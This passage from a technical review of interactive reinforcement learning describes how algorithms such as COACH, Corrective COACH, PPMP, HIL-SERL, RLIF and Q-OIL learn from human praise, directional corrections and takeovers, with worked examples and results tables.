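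Advise combines this distribution with a value-based learner, Bayesian Q-learning, rather than using it to update a parametric policy. Bayesian Q-learning keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action and computes from these the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies each action's two probabilities and rescales the products to add up to one. If the Q-learner gives the three actions probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02.

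The tests used simulated teachers and small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with 300 episodes of training. Scores measure the gain in total reward over unguided Q-learning, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. With a correct label after every action, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of three rival methods gained 0.58 and 0.16. With correct labels on only a tenth of actions, the gains fell to 0.21 and 0.16. When every action got a label but only 55% of the labels were right, Advise did about as well as unguided learning, while one rival did far worse in Pac-Man, at −2.87. (The paper's table swaps the settings for these last two cases, but its text and graphs agree with the order here.)

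We can infer little about human effort from these results. Advise stores labels separately for each state, so a label in one state has no direct effect on similar states. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 labelled states, Advise still learned faster than unguided Q-learning, but the simulated teacher labelled half of all actions over 50,000 episodes, which no person could do.

### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

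TAMER and Advise treat a person's opinion of an action as fixed. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether that opinion also depends on how the learner has been behaving (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017).

People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. The paper does not give the number of participants. A "bad" dog walked through the forbidden squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants saw examples of all three and learned which kind of dog they had. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

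The dog's behaviour was scripted. Every participant watched three episodes. In the first two, the dog's behaviour was bad for one group, alright for another and good for the last. In the third, the dog always took the detour. The comparison used only the feedback on the first step of the third episode, where the dog took the same action for everyone.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on the detour's first step | Median |
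|---|---|---|
| Bad (so the dog was improving) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (steady) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (getting worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Feedback from the improving group differed significantly from that of each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

An action's advantage changes sign in a similar way. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. The table shows their advantages as a policy learns to choose the best one.

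| Probabilities of the three actions | Average return | Advantage of worst | Advantage of middle | Advantage of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | +3.5 | +8.5 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 8 | −8 | −3 | +2 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 | 9.65 | −9.65 | −4.65 | +0.35 |

The middle action deserves praise at first and punishment later. Praise for the best action fades as the policy chooses it more often. This would help explain why trainers in several earlier studies gave less feedback over time, although fatigue may also have contributed.

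Advantage only approximately matches the feedback in the dog experiment. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet the steady group punished it. Advantage also predicts the harshest feedback for the dog that was getting worse, but the data do not show this. People may have judged the step partly against the dog's past behaviour and partly against the best route. The experiment gives good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

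### The Convergent COACH update

MacGlashan and colleagues based the Convergent COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) algorithm on this idea. The similarly named Corrective COACH learns from directional corrections instead.

The derivation starts from the policy gradient. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. Sutton and colleagues proved that the gradient of the expected return is proportional to an average over the states and actions that the policy visits:

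∇J(θ) ∝ E[Q(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

As with the baseline in REINFORCE, subtracting a number that depends only on the state leaves this gradient unchanged, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own choices. Subtracting the policy's average return from that state turns Q into the advantage A:

∇J(θ) ∝ E[A(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

An actor-critic method would train a critic to estimate A. Convergent COACH uses the person's signal, f, in its place:

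θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

For example, suppose the policy keeps a separate score for each of the three actions above and starts with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. It takes the middle action and the trainer gives +1. The direction ∇ log π is then −0.8, +0.9 and −0.1 for the three scores. With α = 1, the probabilities become 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13, so a single +1 more than triples the chance of the middle action. However, the trainer can praise an action only after the policy has tried it, a limit that doesn't apply to marks made after a rollout.

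The update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change in θ would improve, if the signal on average equals Q(s,a) minus a number that depends only on the state. The advantage satisfies this condition, and so does the advantage plus a constant. A person who raises the feedback for every action in a state by the same amount therefore does not change the expected update. The proof also assumes that training visits states as often as the current policy would, and convergence results of this kind normally require step sizes that shrink over time.

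A real trainer is unlikely to meet the condition exactly. The signals would have to be on the same scale everywhere, so that an action twice as bad got twice the punishment. The trainer would also have to know the learner's current policy, but can only guess at it by watching. The theorem shows that the update is correct for an ideal trainer, and the dog experiment suggests that real trainers are at least closer to this ideal than TAMER or Advise assumes.

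### Delayed feedback and eligibility traces

People usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean. The real-time version of COACH handles this by matching each signal to the action taken d steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent policy directions in which older ones count for less:

e ← κe + ∇ log π(a|s), for the action d steps ago

θ ← θ + α f e

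The decay factor κ lies between 0 and 1, and an action k steps before the matched one gets a weight of κᵏ. At κ = 0 the signal affects only the matched action. If each signal were exactly the advantage of one action, the trace would only add noise, because later advantages average to zero whatever the earlier action was. The trace is useful when a person is judging a whole stretch of behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues used two traces on a robot that chose an action every 0.033 seconds, with d = 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary praise and punishment, κ was 0.95, so an action's weight halved in about 0.45 seconds. For a stronger reward of +4, κ was 0.9999 and the weight took almost four minutes to halve, so one press could reinforce everything the robot had done in a training session.

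### How the readings compare

To compare the algorithms, MacGlashan and colleagues simulated a teacher in an 8 × 5 grid. The learner had to reach a goal with a reward of +5 without crossing a row of cells with a reward of −1 each. The teacher gave one of three kinds of feedback: the task's own rewards, a fixed +1 for each optimal action (plus the rewards for the goal and the bad cells), or the exact advantage under the learner's current policy. They ran every combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times. Q-learning served as the algorithm that treats feedback as reward. The comparison did not include Advise.

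| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | Convergent COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with κ = 0.9 |
| Fixed +1 for optimal actions | Poor, because of praise loops | Slightly the best | Good |
| Exact advantage | Poor for most of training | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Best |

As expected, each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, but COACH learned from all three kinds, given a trace where it needed one. A person could not supply the exact advantage, so the bottom row shows how the algorithms behave under ideal conditions.

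The robot demonstration used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or backing away when it came close. MacGlashan and colleagues trained each one in under two minutes, including checking that it worked. TAMER learned three of the five but failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts, partly because it kept forgetting what it had learned earlier.

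MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to TAMER's use of prediction errors. Suppose that, after many quick presses, TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying still and 4 for driving forward. The robot stays still and the trainer gives a single +1. This is 4 less than predicted, so with a step size of one half the prediction falls to 3, and the robot drives forward next time even though the trainer praised it for staying still. The team produced this effect on the real robot. Under the COACH update, positive feedback always raises the probability of the praised action.

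The only trainer was a co-author who knew how the algorithm worked and deliberately gave feedback suited to it. The demonstration had no unguided baseline, so it cannot show how many trials the feedback saved. The policy was linear in hand-built image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) later extended COACH to deep neural networks.

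### What teachers found frustrating

Criticism tells a learner that a move was wrong but not which move was right, so a learner with four possible moves still has three to choose from. A direction such as "go left" specifies the move. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) compared these two ways of teaching with 24 people aged 18 to 62. Each person trained two learners by voice to rescue someone from a building with a radiation leak. One learner, Advise, took praise and criticism. The other took directions. It moved the way the person said for a set number of steps, remembered the instruction for the states it passed through, and otherwise relied on the same Q-learner as Advise.

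People found the learner that took directions significantly less frustrating than Advise (p = 0.0046). They also rated it as more intelligent, quicker to respond and clearer in how it used their input. They spent less time training it, and it earned more reward, although the number of spoken inputs did not differ significantly. In simulations, Advise learned more slowly with feedback on 98% of steps than the learner that took directions did with directions on 20%.

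Krening and Feigh concluded from participants' comments in an earlier study that frustration depended mainly on whether the learner's behaviour made people feel powerless, whether its choices made sense to them, how complicated their instructions had to be, and whether it acted on those instructions immediately. Participants did not mention training time or reward. Users of the Wargus learner also complained when it seemed to ignore their marks.

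The study compared two complete systems, so the kind of feedback may not account for the whole difference. The learner that took directions always followed them, whereas Advise weighed people's judgements against its own estimates and could repeat an action they had just criticised. Krening and Feigh had also found that people were more frustrated when a learner followed their directions only some of the time. A critique-based learner that responded more visibly might therefore reduce the difference. The study did not include COACH, which changes its policy after every signal.

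## Corrections that say which way an action should change

When an action is a quantity, such as a motor voltage or a steering angle, a person can often see that it was too small without knowing what it should have been. Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar designed Corrective COACH (COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans) for this situation. The person watches the policy run and, just after an action, presses one key for "increase" or another for "decrease". If the action has several components, such as one angle per joint, the person can correct each separately.

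### From a key press to a parameter change

The policy computes its action as f·θ, a weighted sum of features of the state. Ordinary supervised training would change θ in proportion to the error, which is the right action minus the one taken. Here the person gives only the sign of the error, h, which is +1 or −1. Corrective COACH assumes that the error always has the same size, e, and takes a gradient step on the squared error:

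θ ← θ + α·h·e·f

For example, suppose f = (0.8, 0.2), α = 0.5 and e = 1, and the person presses "increase". The two parameters rise by 0.4 and 0.1, so the action in that state rises by 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. That key press also raises the action by 0.25 in a related state with features (0.5, 0.5). Celemin, Ruiz-del-Solar and Kober (2018), in *A fast hybrid reinforcement learning framework with human corrective feedback*, initially set e to half the action's range and then tuned it for each task.

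The step size α comes from a model of the teacher. A second weighted sum, H(s) = f·ψ, predicts which signal the person will give in a state, and each real signal updates it:

ψ ← ψ + β(h − H(s))·f

α = |H(s)|

If H starts at zero and β = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, three presses of "increase" in the example state raise H to 0.20, 0.37 and 0.50, so the third press has the step size of 0.5 assumed above. If the person then alternates between "increase" and "decrease", |H| falls towards 0.11. The reasoning is that repeated signals in one direction mean the action is still far off, while alternating signals mean the person is fine-tuning. A later version adds 0.05 to α to prevent corrections from having almost no effect.

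In fast tasks, Corrective COACH accounts for people's reaction delay as TAMER does, by making f a weighted average of the features from recent steps.

### Two ways to add policy search

Corrective COACH ignores the task's reward, so it stops improving when the teacher can no longer see what is wrong. Celemin and colleagues added a policy search that resembles the cross-entropy method but gives better rollouts more weight, instead of weighting an elite group equally. After every ten rollouts, it rescales their costs to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The new θ is an average of the ten parameter vectors, each weighted in proportion to exp(−cost/λ), where a smaller λ favours the best rollouts more strongly.

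In the sequential combination, a person corrects the policy until they see no way to improve it, and the search starts from the result. In the simultaneous combination, the person's changes replace random exploration. Each rollout starts with the previous rollout's final parameters, and after ten rollouts the search averages the ten sets of final parameters, weighting them according to their costs. If the person gives no corrections during a rollout, the search goes back to random exploration.

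Rollouts build on each other in this way for the teacher's sake. If each one started from a new random sample, the policy might do the opposite of what the teacher had just taught it, and Celemin and colleagues expected teachers to think it was rejecting their advice.

The cost weighting also reduces the effect of bad advice. Suppose a parameter works best at 3 and the cost is its distance from 3. Over four rollouts, the teacher moves it to 1, 2 and 3, and then by mistake to 5. The rescaled costs are 1, 0.5, 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the third rollout gets 91% of the weight and the mistaken one gets 0.6%, so the weighted average is 2.9. With corrections alone, the parameter would have stayed at 5 until the teacher noticed the mistake.

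The filter credits a bad correction in the last second of a rollout with the good behaviour before it, because the cost reflects the whole rollout but the search stores only the parameters from its end. Averaging also dilutes good corrections, which makes the simultaneous method slower than corrections alone at first.

### Cart-pole with wrong advice

Celemin and colleagues used a simulated teacher to control how often the advice was wrong. They tested it on the cart-pole task, in which a cart must keep a pole upright while staying near the centre of its track. The teacher compared each action with that of a policy trained beforehand and signalled which way the action should change. It gave advice less often as training went on, and it reversed each signal with a probability of 0, 20 or 40%. Each method ran 50 times.

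Learning from corrections alone was fastest at first but levelled off at a worse policy than either combination reached. The simultaneous method overtook it after about 30 episodes with no wrong advice, 40 with 20% wrong and 90 with 40% wrong. The simultaneous method also had the best final results, and with 0 or 20% wrong advice it outperformed the simulated teacher's reference policy.

In the sequential method, the teacher gave advice only during the first 50 rollouts. When 40% of the advice was wrong, the search that followed still improved the policy greatly. Its learning curve looked like that of unguided search, but about 300 rollouts ahead.

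Random mistakes like these mostly slow the learner down. With 20% of signals reversed, the average signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times a correct one. With 40% reversed it is 0.2 times, which still points the right way. The teacher model also tends to take smaller steps when signals conflict. A person who misjudges the same situation every time would be a harder test, because the mistakes would not cancel out and only the cost function could correct them.

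### What five people achieved

Five people then taught the same cart-pole task and a pendulum task in which the motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the policy had to swing it back and forth first. On cart-pole, every method that used human advice converged about five times faster than unguided search, and both combinations produced better policies than corrections or search alone.

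On the pendulum, unguided search needed seven times as many episodes to match what people had achieved in 20 corrected episodes. At 10 seconds per episode, that is about 23 minutes of movement instead of just over three. Unguided search eventually outperformed corrections alone, but methods that combined the two did better still.

A third task was to learn which joint angles would bring the tip of a three-jointed robot arm to a requested point. People corrected only the first five episodes, except in the simultaneous method. The combined methods ended with an average error of 7 mm, 40% lower than with corrections alone, and the best run reached 3 mm. Celemin and colleagues attribute part of the error left by corrections alone to the difficulty of judging depth by eye. Unguided search got stuck at considerably larger errors.

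People also tried to operate the systems by hand, including an inverted wedge that they had to keep balanced. The table compares their best attempts after several trials with the results of teaching. Lower scores are better, and the best possible are about −5,000 for cart-pole, −500 for the pendulum and 0 for the wedge.

| Task | Operating by hand | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, simulated | −249 | −4,576 |
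| Pendulum, simulated | −82 | −361 |
| Pendulum, real | −68 | −391 |
| Wedge, simulated | 0.228 | 0.070 |
| Wedge, real | 0.272 | 0.084 |

Corrections can work on tasks that the teacher cannot demonstrate. Nobody balanced the pendulum by hand, and on the other tasks people maintained balance for only a few seconds, though longer practice might have helped. An operator has to react in time at every moment, whereas a correction that comes too late for the current swing still improves the next one.

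Celemin and colleagues report that the combined methods converged "between 3 and 30 times" faster than unguided search across the balancing tasks and the arm. This compares the number of episodes needed and leaves out the time people spent watching and correcting. For individual tasks with human teachers, they give only the factors of five and seven above, and they do not say which comparisons produced 3 and 30.

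### Correcting a movement while it happens

The policies so far choose an action from the current state. For skills such as writing a letter, a robot can instead follow a trajectory. Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019) adapted Corrective COACH to this case in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice*. The robot's position at each moment is a weighted sum of smooth bumps spread over the duration of the movement. A correction at one moment changes the weights of the nearby bumps, so that part of the trajectory shifts smoothly.

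In a first test without policy search, five people wrote each of six letters five times, and a robot arm learned a trajectory from these examples. The people then either gave five more examples or corrected the robot while it wrote the letter five times. On a real arm, corrections reduced the error by 84% and further examples by 31%. The first corrected attempt alone reduced the error by 54%. In simulation, the extra examples made the letter "p" slightly worse.

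The next task added policy search. A simulated arm had to pass through a given point 0.3 seconds into a half-second movement. Five people said which way the hand should move, and a geometric model of the arm converted these directions into changes in the joint angles.

| Joints | Rollouts to cut the cost by 95%, with corrections | Same, unguided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 210 |
| 10 | 30 | about 330 |
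| 50 | 25 | not reached in 500 |

As the number of joints grew, unguided search became slower, as one would expect when random changes can go in more directions, but learning with corrections became faster. People always gave corrections in the same two dimensions, and an arm with many joints can nearly always move its hand slightly by adjusting each joint a little. An arm with two joints sometimes has to change its whole posture, or cannot make the movement at all, so some corrections did harm.

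This probably explains why unguided search reached a lower final cost than the combined method with two joints. The combined method learned faster at first, but unguided search overtook it after about 280 rollouts. After 500 rollouts, unguided search had removed 99.2% of the cost and the combined method 97.9%, leaving the combined method with more than twice the remaining cost.

In the last task, a real robot arm had to swing a ball on a string and catch it in a cup. One of the two teachers was a co-author. Starting from a demonstration, the arm caught the ball after about 60 attempts with unguided search, 10 with corrections alone and 15 with the combined method. Starting from a motionless arm, unguided search needed about 170 attempts, while the other two methods each needed only about five more than they did with a demonstration.

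People mostly stopped correcting once the ball landed in the cup, although the reward function still favoured a more central catch. With a smaller cup, an off-centre ball hit the rim, so people could see what to fix, and corrections alone did about as well as the combined method. The benefit of the reward late in training therefore depends partly on whether the teacher can see the remaining errors.

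Celemin and colleagues report speed-ups of 4 to 40 times for this study, with the ball game and the two-joint arm at the lower end. The upper end is less certain because unguided search never caught up on the 50-joint arm, so at the 95% level the data show only that the gain there was more than 20 times. Celemin and colleagues also warn that in fast tasks with many action dimensions, such as flying a drone, a teacher may be unable to give enough useful advice for the method to learn faster than unguided search.

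### Policies without hand-built features

Corrective COACH depends on features that someone has to design. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state variables, this meant choosing 24 numbers by hand, and Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, could not get a working policy from it. They replaced the weighted sums with Gaussian processes, which predict a value from similar past data and also estimate how uncertain the prediction is. The size of a correction is then

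r = σ_P + σ_H + c

where σ_P is the uncertainty about the right action in this state, σ_H is the uncertainty about how the person would respond to this action, and c is a small constant. The first corrections in an unfamiliar state are therefore large. In Corrective COACH they are small, because H starts near zero, and Wout and colleagues think this is why it was slow to get going on cart-pole.

With a simulated teacher, the new method learned faster than Corrective COACH on the pendulum and cart-pole and also solved Lunar Lander. When four people taught the two easier tasks, the methods did not differ significantly. Corrective COACH coped better with human teachers than the simulations had suggested. Wout and colleagues noticed that people repeated a correction when the first one had too little effect, which the simulated teacher did not do. So tests with simulated teachers can exaggerate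 differences between algorithms. Both methods learned from corrections alone, and the study had no unguided baseline.

Neural networks also remove the need for hand-built features. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts Corrective COACH to neural networks. The resulting method, D-COACH, stores past corrections and trains on them repeatedly, which sped up learning considerably. It needed fewer time steps than DDPG, a standard actor-critic method.

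Stored corrections can become misleading, however. Suppose the right action is 6 and the policy outputs 2. The person says "more", and with e = 1 the learner stores 3 as its target. Once the policy reaches 5, training on this old target pulls it back. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each correction as a set of acceptable actions in the indicated direction. In the example, 5 is as consistent with "more than 2" as 3 is, so the old correction doesn't pull the policy back. This resembles any-label learning from good and bad marks, where the policy also needs only to choose an action from a set. In simulations and on real robots, the method was much more robust to noisy corrections than training on exact targets.

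### Corrections as exploration in deep reinforcement learning

A learner can also use a correction to change only the action it is about to take, then use the reward to judge whether the change was good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (Scholten, Wout and colleagues, 2019) does this with Predictive Probabilistic Merging of Policies (PPMP), a method built on DDPG. PPMP stores the corrected action and its outcome in the replay buffer, and the actor and critic learn from them as from any other step.

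The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the policy is. The actor has ten output layers, each proposing an action, and the variance of their proposals, V, measures the uncertainty. With V_h as an assumed variance for the person's feedback, the correction as a fraction of the action's range is

0.25 + 0.5 × V / (V + V_h)

Every correction therefore moves the action by at least a quarter of its range and at most three quarters. The minimum ensures that people see an effect. In principle, corrections shrink as the policy settles, but Scholten and colleagues set V_h to 10⁻⁸, so a correction stays close to the maximum until V falls below about 10⁻⁶.

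A separate network learns to predict the corrected actions so that the learner can use them when the person gives no feedback. The critic compares each prediction with the actor's own proposal and picks the one with the higher expected return. This reduces the influence of bad advice, as cost weighting does in the simultaneous method, but the selection happens at every step and relies on a critic that is still learning.

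With a simulated teacher, PPMP learned faster than DDPG and D-COACH and ended with better policies on the pendulum, Lunar Lander and a version of the hill-climbing car task. Wrong advice hardly affected it, whereas D-COACH failed when more than 10% of signals were wrong. In one Lunar Lander test, the teacher could fly but not land, and PPMP learned to land from the reward.

Three people also taught PPMP, in four recorded runs each, and the results were similar to those with simulated teachers. On the hill task, performance sometimes dropped, presumably because people assumed after an early success that the learning was finished. All the tasks were simulated, and the method does not account for people's reaction time.

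### Letting a model give the corrections

PPMP still needs a person to watch while it learns. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) collect all the corrections, which they call relative feedback, before reinforcement learning starts. They train a neural network on these corrections to predict which way an action in a given state should change. During reinforcement learning, the learner repeatedly shifts its proposed action a little in the direction the network predicts, until the action barely changes or the number of shifts reaches a limit. It does this in every second episode and stops using the network after a set number of episodes.

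In a simulated billiards task, 500 to 1,000 simulated corrections reduced the training steps by about a third. Achieving the same speed-up with labels that only marked an action as good or bad took five times as many labels. The second task was to steer a four-legged robot to a goal, with a reward only for arriving and a penalty for collisions. Unguided learning failed, but learning with 350 to 500 corrections succeeded. Good-or-bad labels also worked, but took almost ten times as many.

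These gains do not show that corrections are always the form of help that takes the least effort. On the walking task, 50 to 100 demonstrations were enough, and a simple rule for heading toward the goal worked about as well as the demonstrations. Schiavi and colleagues also describe earlier ways of combining corrections with reinforcement learning as incompatible with deep networks, but they overlook PPMP, which would have been a natural baseline.

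In a final test, they chose the corrections themselves from "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal". Collecting 500 labels took less than 40 minutes, or under five seconds each. The resulting policy, trained in simulation, guided a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions.

The same approach can adjust a finished policy if the robot or its surroundings change only slightly. Rotating the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees lowered its success rate from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections raised it to 82%. In a very different building, with doorways and narrow corridors, the original policy succeeded 68% of the time. With corrections of up to 60 degrees, the success rate was 65%. Allowing corrections of any size reduced it to 61% and increased collisions from 4% to 21%. A planner with access to the right directions reached 93% when it could change the actions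 freely, so the poor results came from the learned correction model.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses people's corrections to narrow the search by determining when a robot explores, in which few combinations of joint movements, and roughly how far. The robot then uses the task reward to learn which correction to apply. Narrowing a search from 50 directions to three would raise the typical alignment of a random change with the most helpful direction from 0.14 to 0.58, provided that direction is some combination of the three. The method fixes these directions before autonomous exploration begins, so it cannot discover a kind of movement that the person's corrections never included.

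## Human takeovers during robot learning

In a takeover, a person takes control of the robot from the policy, drives it for a while and then hands control back, whereas a correction changes an action while the policy stays in control. For example, if a robot arm jams a memory card at an angle in its slot, the supervisor can take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the robot's hand when pushed or twisted, straighten the card and return control to the policy.

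A human takeover gives the learner an example action, a sign that something went wrong shortly before, and data from a state that its own policy led to. Demonstrations recorded in advance would probably have missed that state. Learning methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each kind of information.

### Copying the person's actions

The simplest approach treats the person's actions as correct. HG-DAgger adds each state and action from a takeover to a dataset, then retrains the policy on that dataset with the ordinary supervised loss, −log π(a_human|s).

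Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task. If it has seen only flawless demonstrations and never recovers from its first mistake, it spends about 37 steps in error on average. If human takeovers have taught it to recover immediately, it spends about one step in error.

This loss does not include the task's reward, so it does not train the policy to do better than the person. If the person acts poorly, the policy learns to do the same.

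### Takeovers as stored experience

HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) learns from the reward as well. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built it on an actor-critic method. The critic learns to predict

Q(s,a) ≈ r + γQ(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. The reward r is 1 when an image classifier judges the task complete and 0 otherwise. The equation passes the value of a success back one step at a time.

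The system keeps two stores of data. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other collects everything the robot does during training. Takeovers go into both, and each training batch draws half its steps from each store. Suppose the first store holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 2,000 takeover steps, and the second holds 20,000 steps, including the same takeovers. A takeover step then enters a batch six times as often as one of the policy's own steps.

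The policy moves towards a person's action only if the critic predicts that the action will lead to success sooner, because the update has no term for copying the person.

Luo, Xu and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on real robot arms. For most tasks, they compared it with HG-DAgger, an imitation baseline given the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on every task in the table.

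| Task | HIL-SERL training time (hours) | Success with imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29 |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 | 79 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26 |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 | 95 |
| Fit three parts of a shelf | 1 to 2 each | 35 to 79 |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 | 41 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2 |
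| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8 |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46 |

Live takeovers were impractical for the last two tasks, so imitation learning used only demonstrations for them, and HIL-SERL learned the Jenga task from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. HIL-SERL finished tasks in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation learning.

To measure the value of takeovers, the team removed them and supplied 200 demonstrations instead.

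| Human help | Memory card (%) | Dashboard (%) | Pan flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the two assembly tasks, takeovers helped more than about 170 extra demonstrations did. Unguided search never succeeded, so we can't calculate a speed-up over it.

A supervisor has to watch throughout, even though takeovers become rare by the end. The memory-card task took 32,000 steps at ten per second, or 53 minutes of movement in a 90-minute session. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because the critic then overestimates the value of the states that led to the takeovers.

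### A penalty for needing help

A person may notice a mistake without knowing the best way to fix it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows that the car was driving badly, but a car that copies the driver learns only to brake late. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses takeovers as the reward, in place of the task's reward. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0.

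The critic propagates the penalty to earlier actions. With γ = 0.9, an action three steps before the penalised one has a value of −0.9³, or about −0.73, if the takeover was certain to follow. The policy learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers, even if the person drives badly afterwards.

In simulation, Luo, Dong and colleagues varied the teacher's skill at the task. The teacher usually took over when a separate value function scored its action higher than the robot's by more than a set margin. The table also includes takeovers at random moments. A score of 100 matches a reference expert.

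| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen in a robot hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turn a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walk on two legs | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walk on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hop on one leg | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hop on one leg | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF trained a policy to walk well using a teacher that could barely walk, but only when the takeovers were well timed. The teacher decided when to take over using a good value function. With a worse value function, the learned policy was also worse.

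Luo, Dong and colleagues report that RLIF beat imitation at every teacher level. Their results contain one small exception, in which the imitation method HG-DAgger scored 113 on the walking task when the best teacher took over at random moments 85% of the time.

With a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with 100% success. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. One risk is that a supervisor who stops paying attention gives the policy a perfect score.

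### When people take over, and how well they drive

HG-DAgger needs people to control the robot well when they take over, and RLIF needs them to take over at the right times. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do both in *Q-OIL*. Eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, some 40,000 of them under human control.

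To score these steps, the team trained a strong reference policy for each task and estimated the value V*(s) of each state. If a success n steps away is worth 0.99ⁿ, a higher value means the robot is closer to finishing.

The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. The difference was in recent progress, which had stalled or reversed. The researchers modelled this by making a takeover more likely when

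V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

The best fit was k = 9 steps and δ = −0.158. Because δ is negative, the fitted rule responds to clear setbacks more than to standing still. For example, a fall from 0.60 to 0.44 puts the robot about 30 steps further from success.

Lack of progress predicted human takeovers better than the latest action did, but still weakly. On held-out data, a rule based on lack of progress caught 61% of the moments when people took over, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the latest action caught 45%, with 11% of alarms correct, and random guessing scored 8% on both measures.

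People's driving during takeovers was mediocre. The person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. The estimated time to the goal was on average 3.16 times as long after a person's action as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for recorded demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

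These figures may understate how well people did. The reference policy has its own way of doing each task, and its value estimates could be too low when a person grasps an object from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that people and the trained policies often settled on different solutions. The participants also worked from two camera views with simplified controls. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat every takeover as correct.

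### Why Q-OIL needs two critics

Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) treats a person's action as worth trying by adding a small bonus b to the reward for every step under human control. An ordinary critic would pass this bonus back to earlier steps, raising the value of the mistakes that made the person step in.

Suppose a good action leads to success in 40 steps without help, so it is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67. A mistake leads to a 20-step takeover and success after 60 steps, so it is worth 0.55. Each takeover step also earns a bonus of 0.025, the value used in the simulations. If the policy has learned to act as the person did during the takeover, a single critic can add up all 20 bonuses, which are worth another 0.45 after discounting. The mistake then appears to be worth 1.00, more than the good action's 0.67, so the policy learns to make the mistake. Praise loops arise in a similar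 way when a learner adds up future approval.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

Q_task(s,a) ≈ r + γQ_task(s′,a′)

Q_opt(s,a) ≈ r + bonus + γQ_task(s′,a′)

The optimistic critic, Q_opt, includes the bonus for the current step but takes all later value from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. In the example, the mistake is worth 0.55 again. Actions during the takeover still gain 0.025 each. At a value of about 0.6, that is equivalent to finishing four steps sooner, so the policy is more likely to choose the person's action unless another one is clearly faster.

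The policy then maximises

Q_opt(s,a) + λ log π(a_human|s)

averaging the first term over its own actions in all stored states and the second over the takeover steps. The second term is the imitation objective from HG-DAgger, with a small weight of λ = 0.1.

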